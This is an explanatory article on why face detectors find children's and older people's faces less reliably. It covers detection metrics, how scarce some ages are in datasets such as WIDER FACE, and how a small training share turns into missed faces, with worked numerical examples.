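# Age Gaps in Face Detection: How Unbalanced Training Data Causes Them and What Balancing or Reweighting Does

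## What a face detector does and how its accuracy is measured by age

A face detector is a program that finds human faces in a photograph or video frame. It draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each face and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. Modern detectors are neural networks that learn from photographs in which people have marked the faces. Those photographs contain far more faces of some ages than of others, and a detector trained on them may find some age groups more reliably. Researchers want to know how much of that difference comes from the imbalance in the training photographs, and how much of it disappears when developers balance the ages or give more weight to errors on the rarer ones.

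Face detection locates the faces in an image without identifying anyone. Face recognition matches a face against known people, age estimation and gender classification label a face, and software that spots AI-generated faces judges whether a face is genuine. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) separate detection from recognition and classification in this way in *WIDER-FAIR*, but not all researchers do. In a footnote to *Enhancing Fairness in Face Detection in Computer Vision Systems*, a 2022 paper from Amazon, Yang, Gupta and colleagues complain that some researchers write "face detection" when they mean classifying faces without locating them. The distinction matters because evidence about one task may not hold for another. For example, a detector can miss a face altogether, while a gender classifier is given the face and can only mislabel it.

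If a detector misses a face, later software can't process it. Yang and colleagues point out that a security system can't check a person's identity if the detector returns no box. *BlazeFace* (Bazarevsky, Kartynnik and colleagues, 2019) describes its phone detector as a possible first step for virtually any application that deals with faces. *InfantFace* (Bin-Obaid, Cobo and colleagues, 2026) aims to locate newborns' faces on hospital video so that other software can score pain or raise an alarm when breathing stops. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 children's faces and a recogniser correctly identifies 95% of the faces it receives. Only 85 or 86 of the children are correctly identified, although a test of the recogniser alone would give 95%.

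### From an image to a set of boxes

Many detectors start from a fixed grid of candidate boxes, called anchors. *RetinaFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2019) uses 102,300 of them for an image of 640 by 640 pixels. The anchors are squares with sides from 16 to about 406 pixels, and three quarters of them belong to the finest grid, which is meant for tiny faces. For each anchor, the network computes the probability that it contains a face, plus four numbers that shift and stretch the anchor to fit the face. The program then drops every box whose probability is below a confidence threshold set by the developer.

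The remaining boxes usually include several around the same face. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes that overlap it heavily, and moves on to the next highest. BlazeFace instead takes a weighted average of the overlapping boxes. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) train a general object detector to output one box per object, which makes the clean-up unnecessary.

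If one age group's confidence scores run a little lower than the rest, the developer's choice of threshold changes the size of the gap between groups. For example, a face with a score of 0.45 counts as found if the threshold is 0.4 and missed if it is 0.5.

A few detectors recur in the research on demographic gaps:

- **MTCNN**, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Joint Face Detection and Alignment using Multi-task Cascaded Convolutional Networks*, introduced, runs three small networks in a row: one proposes candidate windows, the next rejects most of the false ones, and the last settles the box and marks five points on the face.
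- **RetinaFace** does the whole job in a single pass and comes in a heavy version with 29.5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and a light one with under half a million.
- **BlazeFace** is Google's small, fast detector for phones, and it works best on faces close to the camera.
- **DSFD** is a very large and accurate detector, with about 120 million parameters.
- **YOLO-based detectors** adapt a family of general object detectors, "You Only Look Once", to faces; Qi, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *YOLO5Face*, justify this on the ground that a face is just another object.

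*Weave Mamba Fusion* (Kim and Jung, October 2026) presents WeaveFace, a face detector with only 0.34 million parameters and a new way of combining coarse and fine views of the image. WeaveFace still uses RetinaFace's training objective, so the older papers remain a fair guide to how detectors learn.

### What training minimises

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. In its basic form the loss has two parts:

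loss = face/background loss + λ × box loss

The face/background loss penalises wrong scores. If y is 1 for an anchor on a face and 0 for an anchor on background, and p is the network's probability that the anchor holds a face, the penalty is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

A true face that gets a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that gets 0.1 adds about 2.3, so a missed face adds more than twenty times as much as one detected with high confidence. The box loss penalises badly placed boxes. RetinaFace compares the four predicted box numbers with the true ones, and each difference d adds d²/2 if |d| is smaller than 1 and |d| − 1/2 otherwise. Background anchors have no true box, so the box loss applies only to anchors on faces. The constant λ sets the balance between the parts of the loss. Deng and colleagues use 0.25, and Kim and Jung use 2. Both detectors add a further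 term for facial landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth.

More than 99% of RetinaFace's anchors fall on background. To keep these from outweighing the few that fall on faces, Deng and colleagues keep only the background anchors with the highest losses, with at least three for each face anchor. Detector designers have dealt with this imbalance between faces and background for years, but the loss does not include age. A person's age affects training only through what the face looks like and how many similar faces the training set contains.

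### Hits, misses and false boxes

To grade a detector, evaluators need a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. The usual rule relies on intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area that both boxes share / area that the two boxes cover together

An IoU of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no overlap. Most evaluators count a face as found when the IoU is at least 0.5, which is stricter than it sounds. If the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right and 20 too low, the shared area is 6,400 pixels and the combined area is 13,600. The IoU is then 0.47, so the face counts as missed.

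Whether a detection counts as correct also depends on how carefully people drew the true boxes. Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2022), in *Are Face Detection Models Biased?*, checked supposed failures of DSFD and RetinaFace by hand and found that many were good detections, marked as failures because the annotators had drawn loose boxes and the detectors had drawn tight ones. A tight box of 70 by 70 pixels inside a loose one of 100 by 100 has an IoU of 0.49. In their test set this mostly lowered the measured accuracy for men, and it could do the same for any age group whose boxes are small or loose.

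With the rule in place, every outcome is a true positive (TP, a face found), a false negative (FN, a face missed) or a false positive (FP, a box with no face behind it). Two basic measures follow:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall is the share of true faces that the detector finds; precision is the share of its boxes that contain a face. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Benchmarks therefore tend to quote average precision (AP), which covers all thresholds at once. The evaluator lowers the threshold step by step, notes recall R and precision P at each step n, and adds up

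AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ,

which is the area under the curve of precision against recall. WeaveFace's headline figure of 91.41% is an AP, averaged over the three difficulty levels of WIDER FACE, the standard benchmark.

An AP score depends on the IoU threshold used. AP50 uses a threshold of 0.5. AP50:95 averages over ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and gives much lower scores for the same detector. On one set of celebrity photographs, the InfantFace detector, before any fine-tuning, scored 0.96 on AP50 but 0.34 on AP50:95 because it found the faces but placed the boxes loosely.

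### Why age gaps are measured by recall

AP is the standard measure, but Yang and colleagues compare age groups by recall because AP depends partly on precision, which false detections lower. A false box on a patch of wall has no age, so it can't be counted against a particular group. A missed face can be, using the age judged by the people who labelled the photograph, and recall counts these misses. Moussi and colleagues also use recall.

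Recall does not count false boxes. A detector that covered the whole image with boxes of every size and position would find every face in every age group, so it would have no age gap even though it would be useless. Recall by age is therefore informative only when the detectors being compared produce roughly similar numbers of false boxes, which readers have to check separately.

*Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) measures how stable a detector's output is under noise. Its photographs had no true boxes marking the faces, so the study took each detector's output on the clean image as the truth and measured how far that output changed after adding blur, snow or other noise. A face that the detector misses in both versions does not count as an error. The results therefore do not show what share of older people's faces a detector finds in ordinary pictures.

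Once each of K age groups has its own recall, r₁ to r_K, four summaries are in use:

- overall recall = all faces found / all faces in the test
- group-average recall: r̄ = (r₁ + … + r_K) / K
- age gap = highest group recall − lowest group recall
- between-group spread = √{[(r₁ − r̄)² + … + (r_K − r̄)²] / K}

Yang and colleagues call the group average the "calibrated detection rate" and the spread "bias", while Mittal and colleagues call the spread "disparity". With two groups, the spread is exactly half the gap, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, Mittal and colleagues report a disparity of 6.34 points between men and women for MTCNN, based on recalls of 85.47% and 72.78%, which are nearly 13 points apart.

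The invented counts below show why overall recall is a poor guide to any of this.

| Age group | Test faces | Faces found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 100 | 88 | 0.88 |
| 18–39 | 600 | 564 | 0.94 |
| 40–59 | 250 | 230 | 0.92 |
| 60 and over | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |
| All | 1,000 | 912 | 0.912 |

The detector's overall recall is 91%, but it misses two in five of the oldest faces. The group-average recall is 0.835, the age gap is 0.34 and the spread is about 0.14. If the detector missed every person over 60, overall recall would fall only to 0.882.

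Yang and colleagues average recall over the same ten IoU thresholds as AP50:95. A box with an IoU of 0.82 counts as a hit at seven of these thresholds and a miss at the other three. Their group-average recall is about 65% for the light RetinaFace and 71% for the heavy one, and the shortfall from 100% includes faces that were boxed imprecisely as well as faces that were missed outright. An age gap in this measure also mixes the two kinds of error, so it is not comparable with a gap at a single IoU of 0.5.

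### How many test faces it takes

Recall on a test set is an estimate, and for a small age group it is a rough one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, write about tests of language models, but the statistics of a proportion are the same for faces. The usual 95% interval for a recall r from n faces is

r ± 1.96 × √[r(1 − r) / n].

At a recall of 0.80, the margin of error is plus or minus 12 percentage points with 40 test faces and 2.5 points with 1,000. The margin is wider for the difference between two groups because their squared standard errors add. With 40 faces in each group and a recall of 0.80 in both, it is more than 17 points.

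The test set of Mittal and colleagues has 288 faces. If these were split equally among the four age classes (child, young, middle, old), each class would have 72, and a recall near 0.80 would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. Yang and colleagues had labels for 12,000 faces in their validation set, which allows much more precise estimates.

The formula overstates precision for small groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 data points, its 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when measured recall is at an extreme. If a detector finds all 40 faces in a group, for example, the interval has zero width, as though recall were certainly 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from about 91% to 100% in that case.

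Both formulas also assume that the faces are independent, but faces from the same photograph are not. A detector can miss twenty children in one dark, blurry class photograph. Bowyer and colleagues describe the same problem with exam questions that share a reading passage, where the simple interval is also too narrow.

Small groups do something worse to the summary measures. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the standard ways of summarising differences between groups overstate them on average, because random error pushes the groups' results apart even when the true performance is equal. Suppose a detector has a true recall of 0.80 in each of four age groups and the test has 40 faces per group. By chance alone the best and worst groups will differ by about 13 points on average. With 1,000 faces per group the figure is under 3 points. For the variance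 between groups Lum and colleagues derive the excess exactly:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the groups

The remedy is to subtract the last term. (Their variance divides by K − 1, whereas the spread above divides by K.) Their example uses a model that predicts income, not a face detector. The uncorrected analysis showed a clear difference in true positive rate between age groups, but after a version of the correction that also allows for error in the resampling, they could no longer rule out a difference of zero.

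Testing a remedy is easier than measuring a gap because researchers can run the detector on the same faces with and without the remedy. Yang and colleagues apply McNemar's test to the group with the lowest recall. The test uses only the faces that one version of the detector finds and the other misses, which removes much of the noise caused by some photographs being easier than others.

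## How children and older people come to be scarce in training images

Many face detectors learn from WIDER FACE, the standard benchmark. Its annotators drew a box around every face they could recognise and recorded its pose and how much of it was hidden, but not the person's age, gender or skin tone. The dataset has 32,203 photographs containing 393,703 faces (Yang, Luo and colleagues, *WIDER FACE*, 2016). The photographs come from an older collection, WIDER, whose makers chose types of event, such as parades, funerals and tennis (60 types according to the paper, 61 according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for WIDER FACE*). They took 1,000 to 3,000 pictures of each type from search engines like Google and Bing, then removed near-duplicates and pictures without faces by hand.

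### Adding ages to WIDER FACE

In 2022, Yang and colleagues at Amazon (a different Yang) hired an annotation service to label perceived age, gender and skin tone for 25,000 training faces and 12,000 validation faces. The validation faces come from a separate tenth of the photographs, which developers use to check a detector. Three people judged each face, and the majority answer became the label. If more than one answered "not sure", the face got no label for that attribute.

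Only the validation sample reflects the natural mix of people in WIDER FACE. Yang and colleagues wanted variety in the training faces, so they used a classifier to guess each candidate's group and stopped adding faces from groups that were full. The group for white men filled quickly. The classifier came from *FairFace* (2019), a set of 108,501 Flickr faces labeled by race, gender and age group. Moussi and colleagues object that the classifier's errors can bias a sample chosen this way. It is also unclear how the procedure changed the mix of ages, because the only group that Yang and colleagues name as full is defined by race and gender.

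Yang and colleagues show the age shares in a chart and give no percentages in their text. The caption refers to random samples from the validation set, but they write in the text that the chart covers the whole labelled set, which would include the diversified training faces. They describe the group aged 18 and under as smaller than the others in the training data, although their detector performed best on that group.

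According to Amazon's notes on the released labels, people labelled about 9,000 of the training faces, not 25,000. A classifier trained on those faces then labelled the rest, for a total of about 150,000. An age count from the released training file therefore relies mostly on the classifier's guesses.

The validation labels are a better guide, but they leave out many faces. If the validation photographs are as crowded as the rest, they contain about 39,000 faces, fewer than a third of which have labels. Half of the faces in WIDER FACE are 10 to 50 pixels high. Annotators are more likely to answer "not sure" about faces this small, so the labelled sample probably over-represents large, clear ones. A newer set of labels from Moussi and colleagues covers 16,256 WIDER FACE photographs but records sex and ethnicity, not age.

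### How scarce older adults are

Park, Bernstein and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets*, reviewed the documentation of 92 face datasets and found that only 24 came with any information about age. The datasets came from research papers on face recognition and classification, so the finding applies more to those tasks than to detection.

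Those 24 datasets are hard to compare because they report age in different ways. About 29% give only an overall age range, 25% use numbered bands and 21% give an average. The bands also differ between datasets. One dataset of American adults uses 20–30, 30–45, 45–60 and over 60, while another uses 18–44, 45–59 and 60–74. A third has a top band of "31 and above", and a fourth has only "young" and "old".

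Park and colleagues compare the datasets with the 2010 US census, in which 13.0% of people were 65 or over and 1.9% were 85 or over. Among the datasets with a documented age range, the oldest person in each was 56 on average, and only 42% included anyone over 65. Just one, the Iranian Face Database, included anyone over 85. About 7.5% of its 616 people were over 60, and its median age band was 21–30.

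The survey is good evidence that older adults are scarce, but it doesn't show how scarce. A dataset with a single 66-year-old counts as including older adults, and about three quarters of the datasets had no age information. The survey also did not measure the share of children.

More recent evidence also comes from audits of tasks related to face detection. *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning* (2025) reports far more adults than children or older adults in datasets for reading expressions. To test expression software by age, *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025) used four datasets with children and five with adults, but only one with elderly people. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) examined widely used face datasets and reports that even the two best, FairFace and UTKFace, lacked age brackets such as 0–2 and 70 and over.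 UTKFace's documented ages run from 0 to 116, so "lacked" presumably means "had too few".

Whether a group counts as scarce depends on what share it ought to have. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, describe a measure that makes this choice explicit:

diversity loss = 1 − the lowest ratio of actual share to target share in any group

Suppose the target for people aged 65 and over is 13% and they make up 3.25% of a dataset. The ratio is 0.25, so the loss is 0.75 if no other group has a lower ratio. For age, Lafargue and colleagues take the target from the world's population, because equal shares for every age group would be unrealistic. But a dataset that matches the population can still contain few very old faces. A training set of 25,000 faces with the age mix of the 2010 US population would contain only 475 people aged 85 or over.

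### Who gets photographed and posted

One cause of the shortage is that universities create many face datasets, and students are convenient to photograph. In Park and colleagues' survey, a quarter of the datasets with age information drew on undergraduates. More than half of those 24 datasets recorded ages during in-person photo sessions, which produced small collections averaging about 315 people.

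To get more faces, researchers turn to the web, where celebrities are the easiest people to find with known ages. A program can calculate a film star's age in a photograph by subtracting their date of birth from the date of the photograph. Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool (2015) collected half a million celebrity images from IMDb and Wikipedia for *IMDB-WIKI*. In Park and colleagues' survey, datasets with ages calculated from public records averaged about 169,000 people. The largest collections therefore tend to reflect who is famous and the ages at which they were photographed.

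Petrucci, Ribeiro and Avila (2026), in *Toward Ethical Facial Age Estimation*, describe six datasets that researchers use to train software to guess ages. The source of the photographs largely determines which ages they cover:

| Dataset | Whose faces | Images | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFAD | Users of the social network RenRen | 165,501 | 15–40 |
| CACD2000 | 2,000 celebrities | 163,446 | 16–62 |
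| MORPH | People in mug shots | 55,608 | 16–77 |
| UTKFace | People in everyday photographs | 24,106 | 0–116 |
| AgeDB | Actors, politicians, scientists and other public figures | 16,488 | 1–101 |
| APPA-REAL | About 7,000 people | 7,591 | 0–95 |

The three largest datasets contain nobody under 15, and the three that include young children are much smaller. A wide age range also doesn't mean that ages are evenly represented, since one photograph of a centenarian is enough to extend the range.

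Fame also affects men and women differently. *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020) used an age classifier on two large face recognition datasets, VGGFace2 and MS1MV2. About half of the images showed people aged 30–49. The images of men included fewer people aged 16–29 and more aged 50–69 than the images of women did. Older women may therefore be scarcer than the figures for older people as a whole suggest.

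WIDER FACE depends less on celebrities because its images come from searches for types of event, but the choice of events also favours some ages. About a quarter of the 60 types are sports, and others include soldiers on patrol, stock markets, surgeons and press conferences. "Students Schoolkids" is the only type that names children, though "Family Group" and "Picnic" probably include some. No type refers to older people or to a place where they are especially common, such as a care home. Search engines also return only pictures that somebody has posted, and Park and colleagues point out that older people have less data on the web.

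### Consent and children's images

Children are not scarce in every image collection, because parents and schools post many pictures of them. Petrucci and colleagues cite a study that found children in 15.39% of the images in a captioning dataset built from Instagram. They also cite Human Rights Watch, which found identifiable photographs of Brazilian and Australian children in LAION-5B, a huge dataset collected from the web.

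Such cases have led to calls to keep children out of training data. A child can't give informed consent to a use that may still affect them as an adult, and the people who post the pictures rarely have training datasets in mind. Responsible Data for Children, an initiative of UNICEF and The GovLab at New York University, argues that avoiding children's data is often the safest course.

So far, though, these concerns seem to have held researchers back very little. Petrucci and colleagues complain that age-estimation researchers use children's images "without restrictions". Consent therefore probably explains little of the shortage in older collections such as WIDER FACE, though it could matter much more for new ones.

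Petrucci and colleagues propose training only on people aged 18 to 59, to encourage researchers to do without children's images. When they trained nine age estimation methods this way, performance on the excluded ages was on average 46.4% worse than with ordinary training. A face detector might lose less, because it only has to find a child's face, whereas an age estimator trained without children's images tends to guess an adult age for a child.

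### Faces that an earlier detector missed

Many face datasets contain only faces that an earlier detector found. Their makers run the detector over a large collection of photographs, then ask people to label the faces it detected.

Collecting training faces with an existing detector can make a rare group even rarer. Suppose a set of photographs contains 10,000 faces, of which 1,000 belong to older people, and the detector finds 60% of the older faces and 90% of the rest. The resulting dataset has 8,700 faces, 600 of them older, so the share of older faces drops from 10% to 6.9%. The 400 older faces it missed would also have been the most useful for training a better detector.

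The effect on testing is worse. If researchers test the same detector on the new dataset, it will find essentially every face in both groups, and the 30-point gap will vanish. A different detector will also tend to look better than it should, because the dataset lacks the faces that are hardest to detect. Yang and colleagues make this objection to the tests in *FairFace* and in *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* (2022). The objection applies less clearly to MIAP, one of the datasets in the second paper, because annotators drew boxes around the people in its photographs by hand.

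Other datasets use the same filter. *Bridging the gap in FER* removed images without a detectable face from its training data. *On the effect of age perception biases for real age regression* (2019) found that the ready-made face crops in APPA-REAL included wrongly detected faces and things that were not faces, and switched to a more robust detector.

WIDER FACE and the small test set that Mittal and colleagues labelled avoid this problem because people drew the boxes by hand. But human annotators leave people out too. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021) describes how the labelling procedure for Open Images, a large general dataset with separate labels for "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", left some people without a box. For MIAP, the project asked annotators to box every person first and add a perceived age range afterwards. This order matters because detector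 training treats an unboxed face as background.

### Errors in perceived age

Almost all of these figures depend on estimates of people's ages. An algorithm estimated the ages in UTKFace, and a person then checked them. Dooley and colleagues considered exact ages from photographs so unreliable that they grouped UTKFace's images into four broad age bands. Park and colleagues cite evidence that crowdworkers more often label men "young" and women "old", so the errors are not random.

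Classifiers also make mistakes, mostly between neighbouring age bands. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) tested the FairFace classifier on photographs of adults with known ages and found it was right about 86% of the time. Its typical mistake was to confuse people aged 20–39 with those aged 40–59.

Even near misses like these can badly distort a group's measured size and recall when the group is small. Suppose a test has 900 middle-aged faces and 100 old ones, and a detector finds 90% of the middle-aged faces and 60% of the old ones. If annotators put one face in ten in the wrong group, the "old" group will contain 90 middle-aged faces and 90 old ones. Measured recall for that group is then 75%, and the age gap shrinks from 30 points to about 15. The group also appears to make up 18% of the test when its true share is 10%. Random labelling errors can therefore hide both the shortage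 of older faces and its effect on detection.

Broad bands reduce the number of such errors, since fewer people are close to a boundary, but they hide differences within a band. Dooley and colleagues' youngest band, 0–18, groups newborns with 18-year-olds. About one in seven Americans aged 65 or over in 2010 was at least 85. If a detector found 90% of faces aged 65–84 but only 60% of those aged 85 or over, its recall for the whole 65-and-over band would be about 86% in a dataset with that age mix, and close to 90% in one with hardly anyone aged 85 or over.

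## How a small share of the training data turns into missed faces

The loss that training minimises is an average over many faces, so an age group's influence on it depends on the group's training share, the fraction of the training faces that belong to it. If K age groups have training shares α₁ to α_K and average losses L₁ to L_K, the faces contribute

L = α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + … + α_K L_K.

Background anchors add another term, which isn't tied to any age group. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) splits a model's expected error in the same way, weighting each group's error by its share of the population.

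A group with 5% of the faces therefore has about 5% of the weight in the average loss. Suppose that group is people over 65, and a small change to the parameters would lower the average loss for everyone else by 0.01 but raise it for them by 0.1. The overall average would fall by 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 and rise by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, which is a net decrease, so training will make the change. The overall average would go up only if the increase for older faces were more than 19 times the decrease for the others.

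Older faces influence training more when the detector does poorly on them, because badly detected faces have higher losses. If they make up 5% of the training faces and their average loss is three times the average for the rest, they account for about 14% of the total loss. This partly corrects the imbalance, but only after the detector has become worse at finding older faces than others.

*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the compromise with a model that has one adjustable number, x. The majority's loss is lowest at x = 0 and the minority's at x = c. If δ is the minority's weight relative to the majority's, the total loss is lowest at x = δc/(1 + δ). With a split of 95 to 5, that is 0.05c, a twentieth of the way to the minority's best value. Adding more photographs in the same proportions wouldn't change this value. A real network has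 many parameters and can use some of them for features that only the minority has, so it doesn't have to compromise this badly.

### Common faces come first

Networks tend to learn what suits the majority first. Bachoc and colleagues prove that if the minority's part of the loss is small enough, every solution that training on all the data could reach is close to one that ignores the minority, which they call a stereotypical predictor. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier on the majority alone, then continued on the full data, about 3% of which belonged to the minority. The second stage changed the parameters by only 0.6% but took 469 passes through the data, because the loss is almost flat around the stereotypical predictor.

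The delay was less extreme in ordinary training from a random start. On the same data, a classifier reached 99% accuracy overall after 100 passes and on the minority after 140. In a set of satellite images, about 3% were bluish, and accuracy on those took 45% longer to reach 90%. A developer who stops training when overall accuracy looks good may therefore stop too early for the rarer group. In a test with everyday objects, the delay was shorter for larger networks but did not disappear. Most of these accuracies were measured on the training images, so they show how long a network takes to fit the rare examples it has. A network with only a few such examples may fit them perfectly and still miss similar faces in new photographs.

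The training algorithm also affects how well a model learns a minority. Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, study minorities that nobody has labelled, such as older faces in a dataset without ages. They compared plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each parameter in proportion to its effect on the loss, with AdamW and Muon, which rescale the steps. Models trained with AdamW and Muon learned the minorities better on image, text and tabular data. In earlier, preliminary tests, Bachoc and colleagues found about the same relative delay with AdamW as with SGD, so a better algorithm probably shortens the delay without removing it.

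A group's size is only one factor in whether a network favours it. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) derived exactly how a simple linear classifier trains and found that different properties of the groups matter at different stages, so the favoured group can change during training. An age gap measured halfway through training may therefore be a poor guide to the final one.

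### Lower scores meet a shared threshold

A detector that has learned less about a group tends to give its faces lower confidence scores, partly because a score reflects how often similar-looking patches in the training data were faces. For example, a pale, smooth, blurred patch could be a baby's face or a cushion. Suppose half of the training faces belong to infants, and 160 training patches look like this: 90 infant faces, 10 adult faces and 60 pieces of background. A well-fitted network gives such a patch a score of 100/160, or about 0.63. If the infants' share is cut to 5% and adults replace them, there are 9 infant faces, 19 adult faces and the same 60 pieces of background, so the score falls to 28/88, or about 0.32. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector would then miss a baby's face that it would have found with the original training data.

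*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) proves a general version of this for classifiers fitted to pooled data. Unequal group sizes can create a gap even if the examples within each group stay the same, and the gap grows at least in proportion to the imbalance. The theorem requires that, among borderline cases that look alike, those from the smaller group are more likely to be positives, as they are in the example above. If they aren't, the gap need not appear.

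The threshold then turns a difference in scores into a difference in recall. To see how large this effect can be, we can convert each score p to log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], so that 0.5 becomes 0. Suppose the log-odds for younger adults' faces follow a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the log-odds for older faces have the same spread but a mean of 1.

| Confidence threshold | Recall, younger adults | Recall, older people | Gap in points |
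|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 99% | 92% | 7 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 84% | 14 |
| 0.6 | 94% | 72% | 22 |

Every row uses the same detector. A developer who raises the threshold to remove false boxes triples the gap, because many more of the older faces have scores just above the previous threshold. Giving older faces their own lower threshold is awkward, since the program has to decide whether a box holds a face before other software can estimate the person's age.

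Poor image quality makes this worse. If blur lowers all the log-odds in the example by 0.5, recall at a threshold of 0.5 drops by about 4 points for younger adults and 15 for older people. This might help explain why Dooley and colleagues found that noise changed detectors' output more for the oldest group than for middle-aged people in every dataset they tested. But they didn't examine the scores, and older faces could also be more sensitive to noise for other reasons.

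### Every age has the same label

So far the argument resembles the standard account of class imbalance, in which a classifier learns a rare label poorly. A network trained on 9,900 cats and 100 dogs can be right 99% of the time by labelling every image "cat", and each cat image pushes it towards doing so. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) explains why networks learn rare classes late and why accuracy on them can fall at the start of training.

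Age groups in face detection all share the label "face", so training on a photograph of a 30-year-old pushes the network towards the answer that is also right for an 80-year-old. The detector learns about eyes, noses and mouths in general from adult faces, and much of that carries over to the very old and the very young. A small training share is therefore much less damaging than it would be if "old face" were a separate label.

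Moussi and colleagues tested how leaving a group out of the training data affects detection of that group, though for ethnicity and sex instead of age. They trained versions of a YOLOv5 detector on WIDER FACE, each with one group left out but the same number of images, and tested them all on the same photographs. The detector trained without Asian faces found 92.0% of Asian faces, slightly more than the detectors trained without Black or Indian faces. Leaving out Indian faces also made little difference to recall (the share of faces found) for Indian faces. But recall for Black faces was 83.5% when they were left out, compared with 85.7% and 86.5% when another group was. Leaving out women lowered recall for women from 76.0% to 74.5%, and leaving out men lowered recall for men from 73.0% to 71.1%.

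These losses are small for removing a whole group, which suggests that detectors learn most of what they need from other people's faces. The detector trained on everyone also gives reason to doubt that a group's share of the images determines its recall. It found white people's faces slightly less often than Asian and Indian faces, even though white people appear in about 71% of the images. But Moussi and colleagues average only three training runs, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

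How much training on one group helps another probably depends on how differently the network represents them. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned classifiers, meaning they trained existing models further on a chosen dataset. They varied one group's share of that dataset from 0% to 100% while keeping the total size fixed. In chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether they made up all of the fine-tuning images or none. In photographs of skin, accuracy for images from one source was almost 10% lower when the fine-tuning data contained none from that source. A group's share mattered more when the network's internal representations of the groups were further apart. Neither a group's initial scarcity nor its initial accuracy reliably predicted whether it would benefit from more data.

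That is a problem for choosing which ages to add from a chart of age shares. But the X-ray result is less dramatic than it sounds, because Alloula and colleagues started from a model trained on a random sample of the full dataset, so it had already learned from older patients before fine-tuning.

What a detector learns from adult faces is likely to carry over least to infants. Onal Ertugrul, Ahn and colleagues (2022) report in *Infant AFAR* that infants have larger eyes relative to their faces, a smaller jaw, smoother skin, and less texture and fewer wrinkles than adults. A detector that relies on the shadow under a brow or the line of a jaw would get less information from an infant's face.

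Onal Ertugrul and colleagues tested networks that recognise facial movements, such as a lowered brow, in faces that other software has already found, so their results don't measure face detection. On videos of four-month-olds, they compared a network trained on adults with one trained on infants from the same set of videos. For the lowered brow, agreement with human coders was 0.74 for the adult-trained network and 0.88 for the infant-trained one, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the two were almost equal on the area under the curve, a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, at 0.82 and 0.83. The adult-trained network ranked the video frames nearly as well, and most of its disadvantage came from using the usual cut-off of 0.5, which didn't suit its scores on infants. For smiles, the infant-trained network was better on both measures.

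### Share, number and variety

A group's share of the training faces sets its weight in the loss, while the number of those faces limits how much the network can learn about the group. A 4% share for older people could mean 400 faces in a set of 10,000 or 40,000 in a set of a million.

Rolf and colleagues propose a formula that separates a group's own number of examples, n_g, from the total number, n:

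error of group g ≈ σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g

The first term shrinks as the group's own examples increase, and the second shrinks as the whole dataset grows, whichever group the new examples come from. The last term, δ_g, stays the same however much data is added. The constants σ_g and τ_g set how much each kind of data matters. If σ_g is 0, faces from every group help equally, and if τ_g is 0, only the group's own examples help. Face detection probably falls between these cases, because a detector can learn what eyes look like from any face but can learn infant proportions only from infants' faces.

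The exponent p controls how quickly the returns diminish. At p = 0.5, halving the first term takes four times as many examples, and at p = 0.2 it takes 32 times as many. Rolf and colleagues estimated values of about 0.5 for a task with everyday objects. For classifying skin lesions in patients aged 55 and over they got 0.2, and the fit suggested that images of younger patients barely helped with the older group. They warn against relying on individual estimates, because quite different values can fit the same results. They also used ten small pilot samples of book reviews to choose the best share for one group in a larger dataset, and the answers ranged from nearly 0% to 82%.

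A simplified version shows the typical pattern. Drop the term for the total and let

error = 0.05 + 2/√n,

where n is now the group's own number of faces. The table starts with 10,000 majority faces and 400 minority faces, then swaps some of the majority for minority faces so that the total stays at 10,400. The last column assumes that the people in the test photographs keep the original mix.

| Majority faces | Minority faces | Majority error | Minority error | Overall error |
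|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 400 | 7.0% | 15.0% | 7.3% |
| 8,800 | 1,600 | 7.1% | 10.0% | 7.2% |
| 5,200 | 5,200 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 7.8% |

Replacing 1,200 of the majority's training faces with minority faces lowers the minority's error by 5 points and raises the majority's by just over 0.1, because the majority still has many faces left. The overall error falls slightly. Replacing another 3,600 closes the remaining gap, but it lowers the minority's error by only 2.2 more points and raises the overall error.

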